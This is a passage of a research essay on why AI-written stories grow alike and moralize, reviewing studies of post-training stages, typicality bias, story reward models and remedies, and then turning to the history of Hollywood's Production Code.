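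Access to one idea raised novelty ratings by 5.4%, and access to five raised them by 8.1%. Usefulness ratings, which measured how suitable and publishable a story seemed, rose by 3.7% and 9.0% respectively. People who had done poorly on a separate creativity test gained the most, while those who had done best gained almost nothing.

The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser measured how close each story was to the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one idea from the model raised this figure by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Unaided stories already averaged about 90, so similarity rose by roughly 1%. Later papers often describe the increases as 10.7% and 8.9%, but these are percentages of the 8.1-point range among the unaided stories. The effect is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a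 social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using the model but readers get less variety.

Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, attribute the similarity of the stories to the experiment's design, in which every writer on a topic received ideas from the same short prompt. When they ran one of these prompts 30 times, the ideas had an average similarity of 91 out of 100. They then had GPT-4o write ideas in the manner of ten invented people, such as a comedy lover from the Caribbean, and similarity between ideas from different personas fell to 83. In a new experiment with 97 writers, stories that drew on the personas' ideas were no more alike than stories written without AI help.

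Wan and Kalman changed the ideas on purpose, so their result is not a straightforward failure to replicate. They also had no group that received the original, uniform ideas, and they estimated that they had only a 55% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. Their result makes it plausible that varied suggestions protect variety, but a larger study is needed to test this.

Other research is divided. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, combines six comparisons with 1,017 participants and finds that people working with AI produced less varied ideas, by 0.86 standard deviations. The effect is large, but the estimate is imprecise and rests on few comparisons. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) follows stories over many rounds in networks of people, of models, or of both. The models' stories were the most varied at first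 and then grew more alike, while the mixed network ended with the greatest variety. The study measured shared vocabulary, so the plots may not have followed the same pattern. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes that earlier experiments rarely varied when in the writing process people contribute. A writer who starts from a model's plot may be more constrained than one who asks for help with a finished draft.

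### Sameness without a moral

Measures of sameness can pick up some moralizing. The instructions that Thennal D K and Hatzel gave their judges list moral lessons among a story's outcomes, so two stories that teach the same lesson count as more alike. But these measures would miss moralizing by a model that gave every story a different moral, and much of the sameness they find has nothing to do with morals. In fifty of GPT-4's endings to the Kafka story, for example, the man's directions to the station include taking the second left.

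## Does preference training cause the change?

Nearly all the comparisons between models and human authors so far used finished assistants, which could have learned to explain their themes at any stage of training, even from human fiction during pretraining. Comparing versions of one model from successive stages can show at which stage the writing changes.

### One model at four stages

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li and colleagues tested four versions of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, the model after DPO, and the finished assistant after reinforcement learning. They used 3,023 human-written stories published in *The New Yorker* between 1945 and 2019, 230 from workshops with 28 recruited writers, and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. They cut each story at four points, from 40% to 90% of the way through, and had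 each version write five continuations from each cut. They compared these with the author's own text.

The researchers measured theme, emotion and style. For theme, they turned each sentence into an embedding and used the distance between neighboring sentences as the size of a jump in subject. They then divided the standard deviation of these distances by their average to score how uneven the jumps were. A story that stays at a kitchen table and then skips ten years ahead scores higher than one that moves in equal steps. For emotion, a classifier labeled each sentence with its main emotion. For style, they used embeddings that capture how sentences are written rather than what they are about, and measured how much these varied from story to story. The table shows the results for *The New Yorker*.

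| Measure | Human authors | Base model | After fine-tuning | After DPO | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of theme | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Sentences showing conflict | 20% | 47% | 11% | 8% | 8% |
| Sentences showing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 26% | 14% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 35% | 43% | 45% |
| Variation in style (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

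The base model's fiction was 8% less uneven in theme than the human authors'. The gap grew to 15% after supervised fine-tuning and 22% after DPO, and reinforcement learning made no further difference. The finished assistant's jumps in theme were slightly larger on average than the human authors', but varied less in size. In one workshop story, the human author goes straight from an evening with friends in a pub to "Election day is finally here". The assistant keeps the scene in the pub, where the friends go on planning a street dance.

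These figures suggest that the base model accounts for more than a third of the shortfall, and that fine-tuning and DPO account for just under a third each. But only the later versions were instructed to keep the same style and bring the story to a conclusion. Li and colleagues therefore ran the base model again with that instruction added as plain text. The next table gives the unevenness of theme in this second comparison. Some values differ slightly from those above because this comparison used matched sets of stories.

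| Stories | Human authors | Base, story only | Base, with instruction | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 0.101 | 0.093 | 0.100 | 0.086 | 0.079 |
| Workshops | 0.095 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.078 | 0.079 |
| StoryStar | 0.107 | 0.109 | 0.110 | 0.093 | 0.083 |

With the instruction, the base model's shortfall almost disappears. Most of the flattening then happens during supervised fine-tuning: about two-thirds of it for *The New Yorker*, a little less for StoryStar and all of it for the workshop stories. Some of this flattening may still come from the format, because the later versions received the instruction as a chat message. Even so, the model had lost much of its unevenness before preference training began.

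Conflict, which here means anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust, fell mostly during fine-tuning. Surprise and curiosity fell by almost half during DPO. This second drop is easier to attribute to preference training, because the versions before and after DPO received identical instructions. Sadness was the main emotion in 9% of the human authors' sentences and 11% of the finished assistant's, so post-training did not simply make the stories more cheerful.

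The base model's high level of conflict is a less reliable finding. It appeared only for *The New Yorker*, where the base model's continuations averaged 12 sentences and the human ones 56. For the other two collections, the base model was close to the human level. The classifier was also imprecise: when it sorted test sentences into four broad groups, it matched GPT-5.5's labels 66% of the time.

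The instruction cut the base model's stylistic variation on *The New Yorker* from 3.0 times the human level to 0.7 times in the matched comparison. Comparing the five continuations of a single opening is a better test of preference training. Fine-tuning reduced the variation among them to 83% of the base model's level, and DPO reduced it to 37%. The instruction was the same before and after DPO, and the lengths were similar, so neither explains the second drop.

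The finished assistant also adapted less to the text it was continuing. The share of sentences showing conflict, surprise or curiosity differed by 17.8 percentage points between the most and least emotional collections in the human authors' writing, but by only 3.3 points in the assistant's continuations. Li and colleagues also compared base models with finished assistants from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and in every case the assistant wrote fewer such sentences. The effect is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to Olmo, but comparing only the first and last versions can't show which training stage caused it.

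### Which stage reduces variety?

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Mind the Gap* that a model's answers to the same request become more alike mainly during DPO. They had each model write 50 stories for each of 53 prompts from Reddit's writing forum. Each story started with the first few words of a different human story, which kept the base models on task. In all five model families tested, the finished assistants wrote less varied stories than their base models, even when both received the same plain-text prompt. Putting the request in chat format usually reduced variety further. For two older generations of Olmo, they also tested the versions between the base model and the finished assistant, and variety dropped most with DPO.

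Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that how much variety preference training removes depends on the training data. They compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including story writing. Olmo's developers trained one line of models, called Think, to reason before answering, using about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. Supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's variety in the Think line, and DPO, the preference training step, removed only another 4%. A second line, called Instruct, was trained on data from a wider range of sources and lost 38% in fine-tuning and 23% in DPO. The two lines ended up with similar amounts of variety, 38% and 34% of the base model's.

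The comparison between the lines is imperfect because the developers started the Instruct line from the fine-tuned Think model, so the Instruct fine-tuning restored some variety that the model had already lost. But the result shows that DPO has no fixed effect. If fine-tuning has already made a model's answers very similar, preference training has little variety left to remove.

Many of the examples used in supervised fine-tuning came from finished assistants such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4, which had already been through post-training. A new model that imitates their answers may pick up habits those assistants learned in preference training. A change that appears during supervised fine-tuning could therefore still come from the preference training of a different model.

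A third group of models was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without fine-tuning or DPO. These models kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, and nearly all of it in stories. But a language model judge chose their stories over the base model's only about half the time, compared with more than 97% for the Think and Instruct models. Those models lost variety, though. Out of 16 stories for one prompt, the number that were effectively distinct fell from 6.9 in the base model to about 2.6. Simply skipping fine-tuning and DPO would therefore be a poor way to get better fiction.

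Papers on the sameness of AI-written stories often cite *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), but that experiment measured variety in summaries of Reddit posts. Kirk and colleagues compared a small model after supervised fine-tuning with the same model after RLHF. When each wrote 16 summaries of the same post, the RLHF model's were much more alike in wording and meaning. A third measure, of how often the summaries contradicted one another, showed no meaningful difference. Early tests on general requests also showed no meaningful difference, perhaps because the measures suit short texts better than long ones.

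One part of the experiment helps separate the effect of the judges' preferences from that of the training method. Kirk and colleagues had the fine-tuned model write 16 summaries of a post and kept the one the reward model scored highest, without any further training. Across different posts, the summaries chosen were about as varied as the fine-tuned model's ordinary ones, or more so, in both wording and meaning, while the RLHF model's were slightly less varied. The reward model's scoring therefore can't fully explain this loss of variety, and training on its scores must have contributed.

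The answer also depends on the measure of variety. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its complete answers, and reports that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affected the two differently.

### Elias the lighthouse keeper

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) searched the training data for words that recur in models' stories. They gave five versions of the request "Write a story" to four small models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, and collected 1,000 stories per version from each model, or 20,000 in total. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" was in 51.2% of them, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name Elias in 26.5%. More than half of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse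 Keeper's Secret".

The frequency of these words in human fiction does not explain why the models use them so often. "Elias" appears 2.7 times per million words in a collection of contemporary novels and 2,428 times per million in the models' stories. Hamilton and Mimno looked for another source in Olmo 3's public training data. The words were rare in the web text used to train the base model. They were more common in the stories used for post-training, but fewer than 4% of those stories contained any of them.

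The share of stories containing at least one of the 11 words rose from 3.0% in the data for supervised fine-tuning to 8.0% in the data for DPO and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning. The total number of stories fell from 68,674 to 6,876 and then 3,408, so most of the stories containing these words were still in the fine-tuning data. There were about 3,000 of them across the three stages, and they seem to have had far more influence than their number would suggest.

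This fits the idea that preference training magnifies small tendencies, but it doesn't prove it. In the DPO data, Hamilton and Mimno counted words only in the preferred answers. If 8% of the rejected stories also had a lighthouse or an Elias in them, training on the pairs would do little to make the model favor those details. The researchers also collected stories only from the finished Olmo model. Stories from earlier versions would show when the lighthouses first become common.

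Hamilton and Mimno suggest a reason for the pattern but did not test it. Many of the stories used in post-training are fan fiction about copyrighted characters or contain adult content. Models may learn to avoid both, and inoffensive stories like the one about Elias would then be the safest choice. This would link the sameness of models' stories to caution, but it would not explain why a story about a lighthouse keeper should end with a lesson.

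### Original or pleasant

Much of the loss of variety could be harmless if the lost answers were bad ones. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested this on a small scale with four-line poems. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and two assistants built on it, Meta's own and Tülu 3, each wrote five poems each on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. In separate tasks, people compared pairs of poems and chose the more original, the more pleasant or the one they preferred.

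The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics but never the most pleasant one. Its winning poem about coffee mentions adenosine and neurotransmitters, while the assistants wrote about aroma and morning. People preferred the base model's poem on one topic and an assistant's poem on the other three. Their preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but hardly with originality (−0.08). If the raters whose choices are used in preference training have similar tastes, they will push models towards pleasant writing even without typicality bias, which is a preference for familiar text.

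This evidence is suggestive at most, because it comes from only 60 poems and a pleasant poem need not have a moral. West and Potts have firmer evidence from a simpler task, in which models had to pick a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base model already picked 7 more often than any other number, and all the assistants favored 7 much more strongly. That includes a version of Tülu that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training, though it was the closest to random of the post-trained versions. Moralizing might develop in the same way, with the base model picking up the habit from human writing and each stage of post-training strengthening it.

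### The missing experiment

Post-training clearly makes stories more alike, and preference training causes part of this. How large a part depends on the model and the data. None of these studies shows whether preference training also makes models moralize, because they measured changes of subject, emotions, style, vocabulary and variety. How evenly a story moves from one subject to the next doesn't show whether it states a lesson. Peeperkorn and colleagues also stopped every story at 500 tokens, so many of their stories may have had no ending to judge.

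Li and colleagues come closest, with a single pair of sentences that they offer as an illustration, not as evidence. In the story, two beings who live in the atmosphere debate whether to help humanity, which might also save the two of them. The human author continues with "First we save an intelligent species from extinction." The finished assistant writes "We save ourselves, and them", which the researchers describe as a cleaner moral formulation.

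No published study appears to have tracked moralizing from one training stage to the next, but the materials for such a test already exist. A researcher could have each of the four versions of Olmo 3 used in *Narrative Flattening* finish the same human-written stories from the halfway point. Every version would receive the same plain-text instruction, which would mention no theme and allow enough length for an ending. Repeating the test in chat format with the later versions would show how much the format matters.

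Readers would judge each ending, including the original author's, without knowing its source. They would say whether it states a lesson, whether the narrator or a character states it, and whether the plot rewards good conduct and punishes bad. Once a language model's answers matched theirs, it could answer the same questions about a larger set. The researcher would also need to compare endings of similar length, because a longer ending has more room for a moral, and to report incoherent endings separately, because the base model will write more of them.

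In *StoryScope*, the share of stories whose narrator comments on the theme was 25 percentage points higher for models than for people. If three training stages each contributed about a third of that difference, a study would need roughly 600 stories from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of any one stage. Li and colleagues generated far more than that.

A jump in moralizing after DPO would point to preference training without showing what in the data caused it. The researcher could first count how often the preferred story in Olmo's training pairs states a lesson and the rejected one does not. The next step would be to train three copies of the fine-tuned model with DPO, changing only the pairs that contain stories. One copy would get the original pairs, another would get pairs chosen so that the preferred story is no more likely than the rejected one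 to state a lesson, and the third would get no stories. If only the first copy moralized more than before, the preferences about stories would be the cause. If the third also moralized more, the model would probably be carrying over a tendency to explain itself from ordinary questions and answers, and changing how people judge stories would not be enough to stop it.

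## By what mechanism would it happen, and do remedies aimed at it work?

Two formulas show how preference training can turn a slight preference for lessons into a strong habit.

The first connects judges' choices to scores. When a judge compares answers A and B to the same request, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer has a reward, r, and the probability that the judge picks A is

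P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

The probability that the judge picks A depends only on the gap between the rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal and about 73% when A's reward is higher by 1.

The second formula describes the ideal result of training on those rewards. A model that pursued reward alone could drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers also penalize it for moving away from the model they started with. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, write the goal as maximizing

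average reward − β · KL(π<sub>new</sub> ‖ π<sub>old</sub>).

Here π<sub>old</sub> and π<sub>new</sub> are the probabilities of the model's possible answers before and after training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far apart they are and is zero when they are identical. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution is

π<sub>new</sub>(y | x) = π<sub>old</sub>(y | x) · e<sup>r(x, y)/β</sup> / Z(x),

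where x is the request, y is one possible answer, r(x, y) is its reward, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer's new probability is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β). DPO fits a model of the same form, as Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) note in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*.

Suppose a starting model ends the story of Pat and Col with a lesson 30% of the time, and judges prefer the version with the lesson in 55 out of 100 comparisons between otherwise equal versions. By the first formula, that preference corresponds to a reward gap of ln(55/45), or about 0.2. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a lesson by e<sup>0.2/0.1</sup>, or about 7.4. The odds go from 30:70 to about 222:70, so the judges' slight preference raises the share of stories with a lesson from 30% to 76%.

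A stronger penalty would limit the rise. The share would reach only 34% with β at 1, compared with 96% with β at 0.05. These numbers are invented, and real training may stop well short of the ideal solution.

The same multiplication can make stories alike even without a preference for stories with lessons. If a story about a lighthouse scores 0.3 higher than an equally probable one about a bus depot, the lighthouse story becomes about 20 times as likely as the other when β is 0.1. The penalty does not guarantee variety, since Skobelev and colleagues cite theoretical work in which common combinations of reward and penalty concentrate a model's answers.

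### A preference for familiar text

Zhang and colleagues propose a more specific cause of sameness. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things that are familiar and easy to process. Judges may therefore favor typical answers even when less typical ones are just as good. The researchers call this typicality bias and add it to the reward:

r(x, y) = r<sub>true</sub>(x, y) + α log π<sub>old</sub>(y | x) + ε(x).

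The first term, r<sub>true</sub>, is how well the answer does its job. The second uses the answer's probability in the starting model as a stand-in for its familiarity, and α is the strength of the bias. The last is noise that depends only on the request, so it cancels out. Putting this reward into the earlier solution gives

π<sub>new</sub>(y | x) ∝ π<sub>old</sub>(y | x)<sup>γ</sup> · e<sup>r<sub>true</sub>(x, y)/β</sup>, with γ = 1 + α/β.

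If α is above zero, γ is above 1, and raising probabilities to a power above 1 increases the ratios between them. For example, if two equally good plots have probabilities of 20% and 10%, the first is twice as likely as the second, but with γ = 3 it becomes eight times as likely.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated for correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers to the same prompt and calculated the probability that two base models assigned to each answer. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other. An answer whose relative familiarity was one standard deviation above average was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to get the higher helpfulness rating than an answer one standard deviation below. In a second test, on four preference datasets, five base models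 assigned the preferred answer the higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs.

Judges' choices do seem to correlate with familiarity, but the reason is less certain. Of two equally correct answers, the clearer one may be both more probable and better. The answers in HelpSteer also responded to general requests, not requests for stories. And the researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while their formula uses the total for the whole answer, so the estimates can't be used directly in the formula for γ.

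Even if typicality bias explains sameness, it doesn't explain morals, because it strengthens whatever was already common. Suppose the starting model has just two possible endings for Pat and Col, one with a lesson at 30% and one without at 70%. With γ = 2, the lesson's share falls to about 16%.

Lessons could still gain share if they come in a few stock versions while open endings come in many, because the formula applies to individual texts, not to kinds of ending. If the 30% consisted of three stock lessons at 10% each, and the 70% of seventy different open endings at 1% each, γ = 2 would raise the lessons' share to 81%. Typicality bias could therefore produce morals if the starting model already gave a few stock morals high probability. Otherwise, training must reward morals separately. Researchers could test this by comparing the probabilities a base model assigns to endings with and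 without a lesson.

Even as an explanation of sameness, typicality bias does not easily account for Elias the lighthouse keeper, because Hamilton and Mimno found that such details are rare in the text used to train Olmo 3's base model. But preference training usually starts from the fine-tuned model, and fine-tuning may already have made lighthouse keepers more likely in that model's stories.

### Where a reward for morals could come from

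A reward for morals doesn't require most judges to like them. If one judge in ten always picks the lesson and the other nine choose at random, the votes again split 55 to 45. They split the same way if 55 judges in 100 love lessons and 45 hate them. The formula gives 76% for both groups.

Skobelev and colleagues describe earlier research showing that when judges have different tastes, training one reward model on all their choices amounts to a Borda count, a voting method that scores each option by how many others each voter ranks below it. The resulting reward is a kind of average that may not match any judge's taste.

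Checklists could also reward lessons that nobody especially likes. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) had judges score stories for coherence, creativity, characterization, fluency and relevance. A closing sentence about trust and forgiveness might make an ending seem more coherent and, if the request mentioned trust, more relevant. It would also make the story longer, and some reward models favor length. This route to moralizing is plausible but has not been demonstrated.

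Safety training is another possible cause. If judges comparing responses to risky requests prefer a story in which the thief repents, the model may learn to make thieves repent elsewhere too. The evidence for this is thin. Among the 101 stories that Hamilton and Mimno traced to a safety dataset, 22.8% contained one of their 11 stock words, compared with 2.6% of the 59,276 stories derived from real users' conversations. But the rate was almost as high, 20.4%, in a much larger set of stories written to follow several instructions at once. The stock words are also names and settings, so their frequency doesn't show how often the stories moralize.

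The judges may also be reward models or other language models. Xia and colleagues tested such judges on 1,133 premises, each with one preferred story and three rejected ones, so random choice would be right 25% of the time. GPT-4o was the best existing judge, picking the preferred story 66.3% of the time. The best of eight dedicated reward models scored 49.7%, and four of the eight did worse than chance.

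A person wrote the preferred story in 509 of these cases, and existing judges did worse on them than on cases where models wrote all four stories. One common scoring method, which uses a language model as judge, picked the preferred story 94% of the time when models wrote all four, but only 54% when a person wrote the preferred one. A reward that favors model-written stories could reinforce whatever those stories already have in common, including their morals.

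The design of the test may exaggerate this bias. Language models helped to pick the preferred story when all four came from models, so the 94% partly measures agreement among models. In the other cases, the task asked annotators only to confirm that the human story was the best or mark the case as unsure, and they confirmed 509 of 600. Xia and colleagues also did not score morals, and one of their prompts for generating stories asked for an ambiguous ending. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether reward models give higher scores to stories with lessons.

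### Lay readers and experts

The choice of judges could decide the outcome. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) tried to explain why some studies find that readers prefer AI writing and others find the opposite. In the earlier studies they list, ordinary readers tended to favor the AI texts, literary experts favored the human ones, and writing students found the two about equal.

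The researchers combined five datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each story, such as readability, sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes in emotion. They trained a separate model for each reader to predict which of two stories that reader would prefer, and recorded which features mattered most to the prediction. The readers fell into two groups. The first, mostly lay readers, gave most weight to readability and richness of language. The second, mostly experts, cared more about how themes develop, how varied the expression is and how emotions change through the story.

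But each dataset had only one kind of reader. Business students and paid online workers judged some stories, while critics and professional writers judged others, including stories from *The New Yorker*. The two groups' judgments may differ partly because they read different stories. None of the features was a stated moral, and readers can be interested in how themes develop without wanting them explained.

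If the groups do disagree about morals, the formula shows how much could depend on which group a developer hires. Suppose lay readers prefer the lesson 55 to 45 and experts prefer the open ending by the same margin. If the starting model ends 30% of its stories with a lesson and β is 0.1, training on the lay readers' choices would raise that share to 76%, while training on the experts' choices would lower it to about 5%.

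### Changing the request

Each remedy changes a different part of this process, so its results also test the explanation behind it. The experiments measured variety, quality or plot logic, not moralizing, so any evidence about moralizing is indirect.

The simplest remedy is a different prompt. Asking for something unlike earlier stories and raising the temperature had not made models' stories as varied as human ones. Zhang and colleagues ask the model for several stories at once, each with its probability, a method they call verbalized sampling. They reason that a model gives its most typical story when asked for only one, but may reproduce the range it learned before post-training when asked for several with probabilities.

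They tested the method on continuations of existing stories. The variety score is based on the distances between embeddings and has a maximum of 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged quality. The table shows averages across the models tested.

| What the prompt asked for | Variety | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| One story | 22.2 | 59.3 |
| Five stories | 29.6 | 56.9 |
| Five stories with probabilities | 34.7 | 56.5 |
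| Reasoning first, then five stories with probabilities | 38.2 | 57.4 |
| Five stories with probabilities, over several turns | 36.0 | 59.0 |

More than half of the basic method's gain came from asking for five stories, without probabilities. People saw less benefit from the plain list. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the differences between stories at 2.74 for single requests, 2.76 for plain lists and 3.06 for lists with probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested short questions, not stories, and found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or slightly worse than, asking for all possible answers.

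The most informative test used versions of Tülu 3 from different training stages. With ordinary requests, variety fell from 22.5 in the base model to 5.3 after DPO, but with verbalized sampling it stayed around 15. The trained model had evidently kept much of its variety, although ordinary requests no longer brought it out. This is consistent with typicality bias as the cause but doesn't confirm it, because verbalized sampling might work whatever had made one answer dominant.

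The method takes more computation, since the model writes five stories for a user who may want one. Quality can also drop in weaker models, as it did for GPT-4.1 mini, from 50.1 to 43.4. The results show less sameness, but not necessarily less moralizing.

### Changing the preference training

In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) changed the DPO training objective so that the model would learn more from good stories that were also unusual. The new objective includes each training story's deviation, which is how much it differs from the others written for the same prompt.

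According to The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range*, the resulting texts were 23% more varied, but a quality score based on Reddit users' preferences fell by 5%. For one prompt, a line spoken to a trembling new king, GPT-4o wrote mostly about nervous rulers, while the much smaller modified model wrote about bear princes and set a supernatural story underwater.

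A change in how the model learns from its examples reduced the sameness, so it isn't an unavoidable result of preference training. But the improvement may not extend to plot. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that stories' openings and emotional arcs still became less varied under methods designed to preserve diversity. Stories with characters as different as bear princes and nervous kings can still follow the same plot to the same consoling end. Chung and colleagues' method also treats an unusual story as unusual whether or not it has a moral.

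### Changing the reward

A better reward model might choose better stories. Xia and colleagues trained their own on about 100,000 pairs of stories. Their first attempt, which used human stories as the preferred examples, scored below 30% on their benchmark, perhaps because the reward model learned superficial differences between human and model prose. They then made the differences harder to spot. In some pairs, for example, a language model rewrote only part of a human story, such as the ending, and the original was preferred. In others, models wrote both stories, but only one had seen the human author's continuation, and its version was preferred.

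Their best reward model reached 75.0%. When it had to pick the best of 16 stories, people ranked its choice below a rival reward model's in fewer than 30% of cases. It was also biased towards stories that mix very short and very long sentences. None of its training data targeted morals, so it could still give a high score to a story that other reward models overvalue for its moral.

Liu, Muston and colleagues (2026), in *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, based their reward on Tzvetan Todorov's narrative theory, which describes a story as passing through five stages: a stable situation, a disruption, the recognition of it, an attempt to repair it and a new stable situation. A model had to rewrite the end of a very short story after one event had changed. It wrote 16 versions for each story, another model scored them, and training favored those that scored better than the rest. A version could get full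 marks for structure with only four of the stages, so the reward did not penalize a cliffhanger.

The trained models, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters, wrote more logical and complete endings than models trained to imitate human ones, and human readers agreed in a blind comparison. But a reward for a sound plot gives the model no reason to stop commenting on it. In one example, a girl called Kimmy dies in a plane crash on the way to Paris. The human version mentions the museums she had wanted to see and her parents planning the funeral, then ends "Kimmy was dead." The trained model's version describes the wreckage at the bottom of the ocean as "a tragic reminder" of the crash. The judge gave both versions full marks.

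### Changing the starting model

Developers can also change π<sub>old</sub>, the probabilities that preference training starts from. The method in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) trains the base model further on varied creative writing before any reinforcement learning.

Skobelev and colleagues give a reason to expect this to help. They proved that as a model gets closer to the data used to fine-tune it, its rate of repetition must approach the data's. In their experiments, three of four small models repeated answers to survey questions 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did, and with enough fine-tuning all four came close to the human rate. On programming tasks, some models began with more variety than people and some with less, and both moved towards the human level. If this holds for fiction, a model fine-tuned on enough human stories should vary its endings,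 and moralize, about as much as the human writers do.

Fine-tuning on one writer at a time is a special case. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon compared short imitations of the same authors by ChatGPT and by trained writers. Expert readers strongly preferred the human imitations when the model had only a prompt. After the model was fine-tuned on an author's complete works, at a typical cost of $81 per author, they preferred its passages for both style and quality.

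The result suggests that the model's prose need not be clichéd. But the passages were at most 450 words long, so they provide little evidence of how a fine-tuned model would end a whole story. Models trained on different authors might also differ from one another while each repeated itself. And a model trained on an author who moralizes would probably moralize too.

The most direct remedy would be to penalize unrequested lessons. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* took a similar approach to villains who give in after a short speech. In the example of Pat and Col, subtracting 0.2 from the reward of every ending with a lesson would cancel the judges' preference and keep the share of such endings at 30%. Subtracting 0.4 would cut it to about 5%, so a penalty only slightly too large would replace the habit of adding lessons with a habit of avoiding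 them. The penalty would also have to exempt stories whose users asked for a moral.

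## How did Hollywood's Production Code shape film plots?

It is still uncertain whether the judges in preference training reward stories for stating lessons, but the evidence on Hollywood's Production Code is clearer. For decades, the film industry's own officials told the studios in writing how their plots should turn out, and historians have read many of those letters.

### Why the industry made rules for itself

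After 1921, seven of the 48 states had film censors, and many towns did too. The film historian Richard Maltby, in *The Production Code and the Hays Office*, reports that more than 60% of American sales and nearly all foreign sales came from places where a public authority could cut or ban a film. Silent films were easy to cut, but cutting an early sound film put the voices out of sync with the picture. Once theaters began installing sound equipment, producers therefore had good reason to learn of objections before filming.

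The studios also feared Congress. The largest companies made and distributed films and owned many theaters, and independent theater owners resented having to rent films in packages. When local people complained about an indecent film, an owner could say it had come with the package. Protestant newspapers took the owners' side, and the owners' association called for federal regulation. Maltby argues that the big companies worried more about antitrust law than about censorship, and that giving way on film content was the less damaging way to keep the government out of their business.

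They had also decided against a rating system, so the same film had to suit everyone. Two men wrote rival drafts of a code. The producer Irving Thalberg was thinking of the adults who went to big-city theaters, where the major companies earned 70% of their revenue. He wrote that the sole purpose of a commercial film was to entertain and that nobody should treat it as a sermon. Daniel Lord, a Jesuit priest recruited by the Catholic publisher of a film trade paper, was thinking of children and small towns. He believed films with consistently admirable characters could become "the greatest natural force for the improvement of mankind".

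The Code the industry published in March 1930 was a compromise. It described films as primarily entertainment, but Lord's influence is clear in its general principles. The first ruled out any picture that would "lower the moral standards of those who see it" and said that the audience's sympathy must never go to "the side of crime, wrong-doing, evil or sin". The others called for "correct standards of life" and forbade ridicule of the law. A list of specific prohibitions followed. A censor can enforce a ban on nudity or swearing one shot at a time, but the audience's sympathy depends on the whole plot, including who the main character is and what happens to them.

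### Enforcement before 1934

Maltby found that Hollywood itself encouraged the familiar story that it adopted the Code in 1930 and ignored it until a Catholic boycott forced it to reform in July 1934. The industry wanted the public to see a clean break with the past in 1934, and critics still call the films made between those dates "pre-Code". Maltby adds that many histories of the period rely on about 25 films, roughly 1% of what Hollywood made from 1930 to 1934.

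He describes a gradual tightening instead. At first, studios chose whether to send their scripts to the trade association's Studio Relations Committee, whose director, Jason Joy, could only advise them. In September 1931 the association made submission compulsory, so that every film would have "a moral argument" that Joy could use to defend it to state censors. It also banned new gangster films. Joy soon noticed that studios short of money had turned to films about sex. A year later he counted 24 films about illicit affairs among the 111 then in production.

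In March 1933, when many people feared the whole industry was close to bankruptcy, Will Hays persuaded the company heads to promise stricter enforcement. A studio official told his producers that the committee's letters now used "it is inadmissible" instead of "it is recommended".

Until 1934, however, a studio could appeal to a jury of fellow producers. Black (1991), in *Censorship*, writes that this jury almost always sided with the studio, so films before 1934 treated controversial subjects more openly. Black therefore sees two periods, whereas Maltby sees a continuous negotiation. They agree that the committee was already changing films before 1934 and that the rules became harder to escape afterwards.

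Joseph Breen, a Catholic publicist who was by then effectively running the industry's committee, worked with priests and other Catholics to organize the outside pressure on the studios that ended the appeals. In April 1934, Catholic bishops announced the Legion of Decency, whose members pledged to stay away from indecent films. Black estimates that seven million people signed. Weekly ticket sales had already fallen from about 100 million in 1930 to 60 million in 1933. The only large boycott took place in Philadelphia, where it reportedly cut receipts by 40%.

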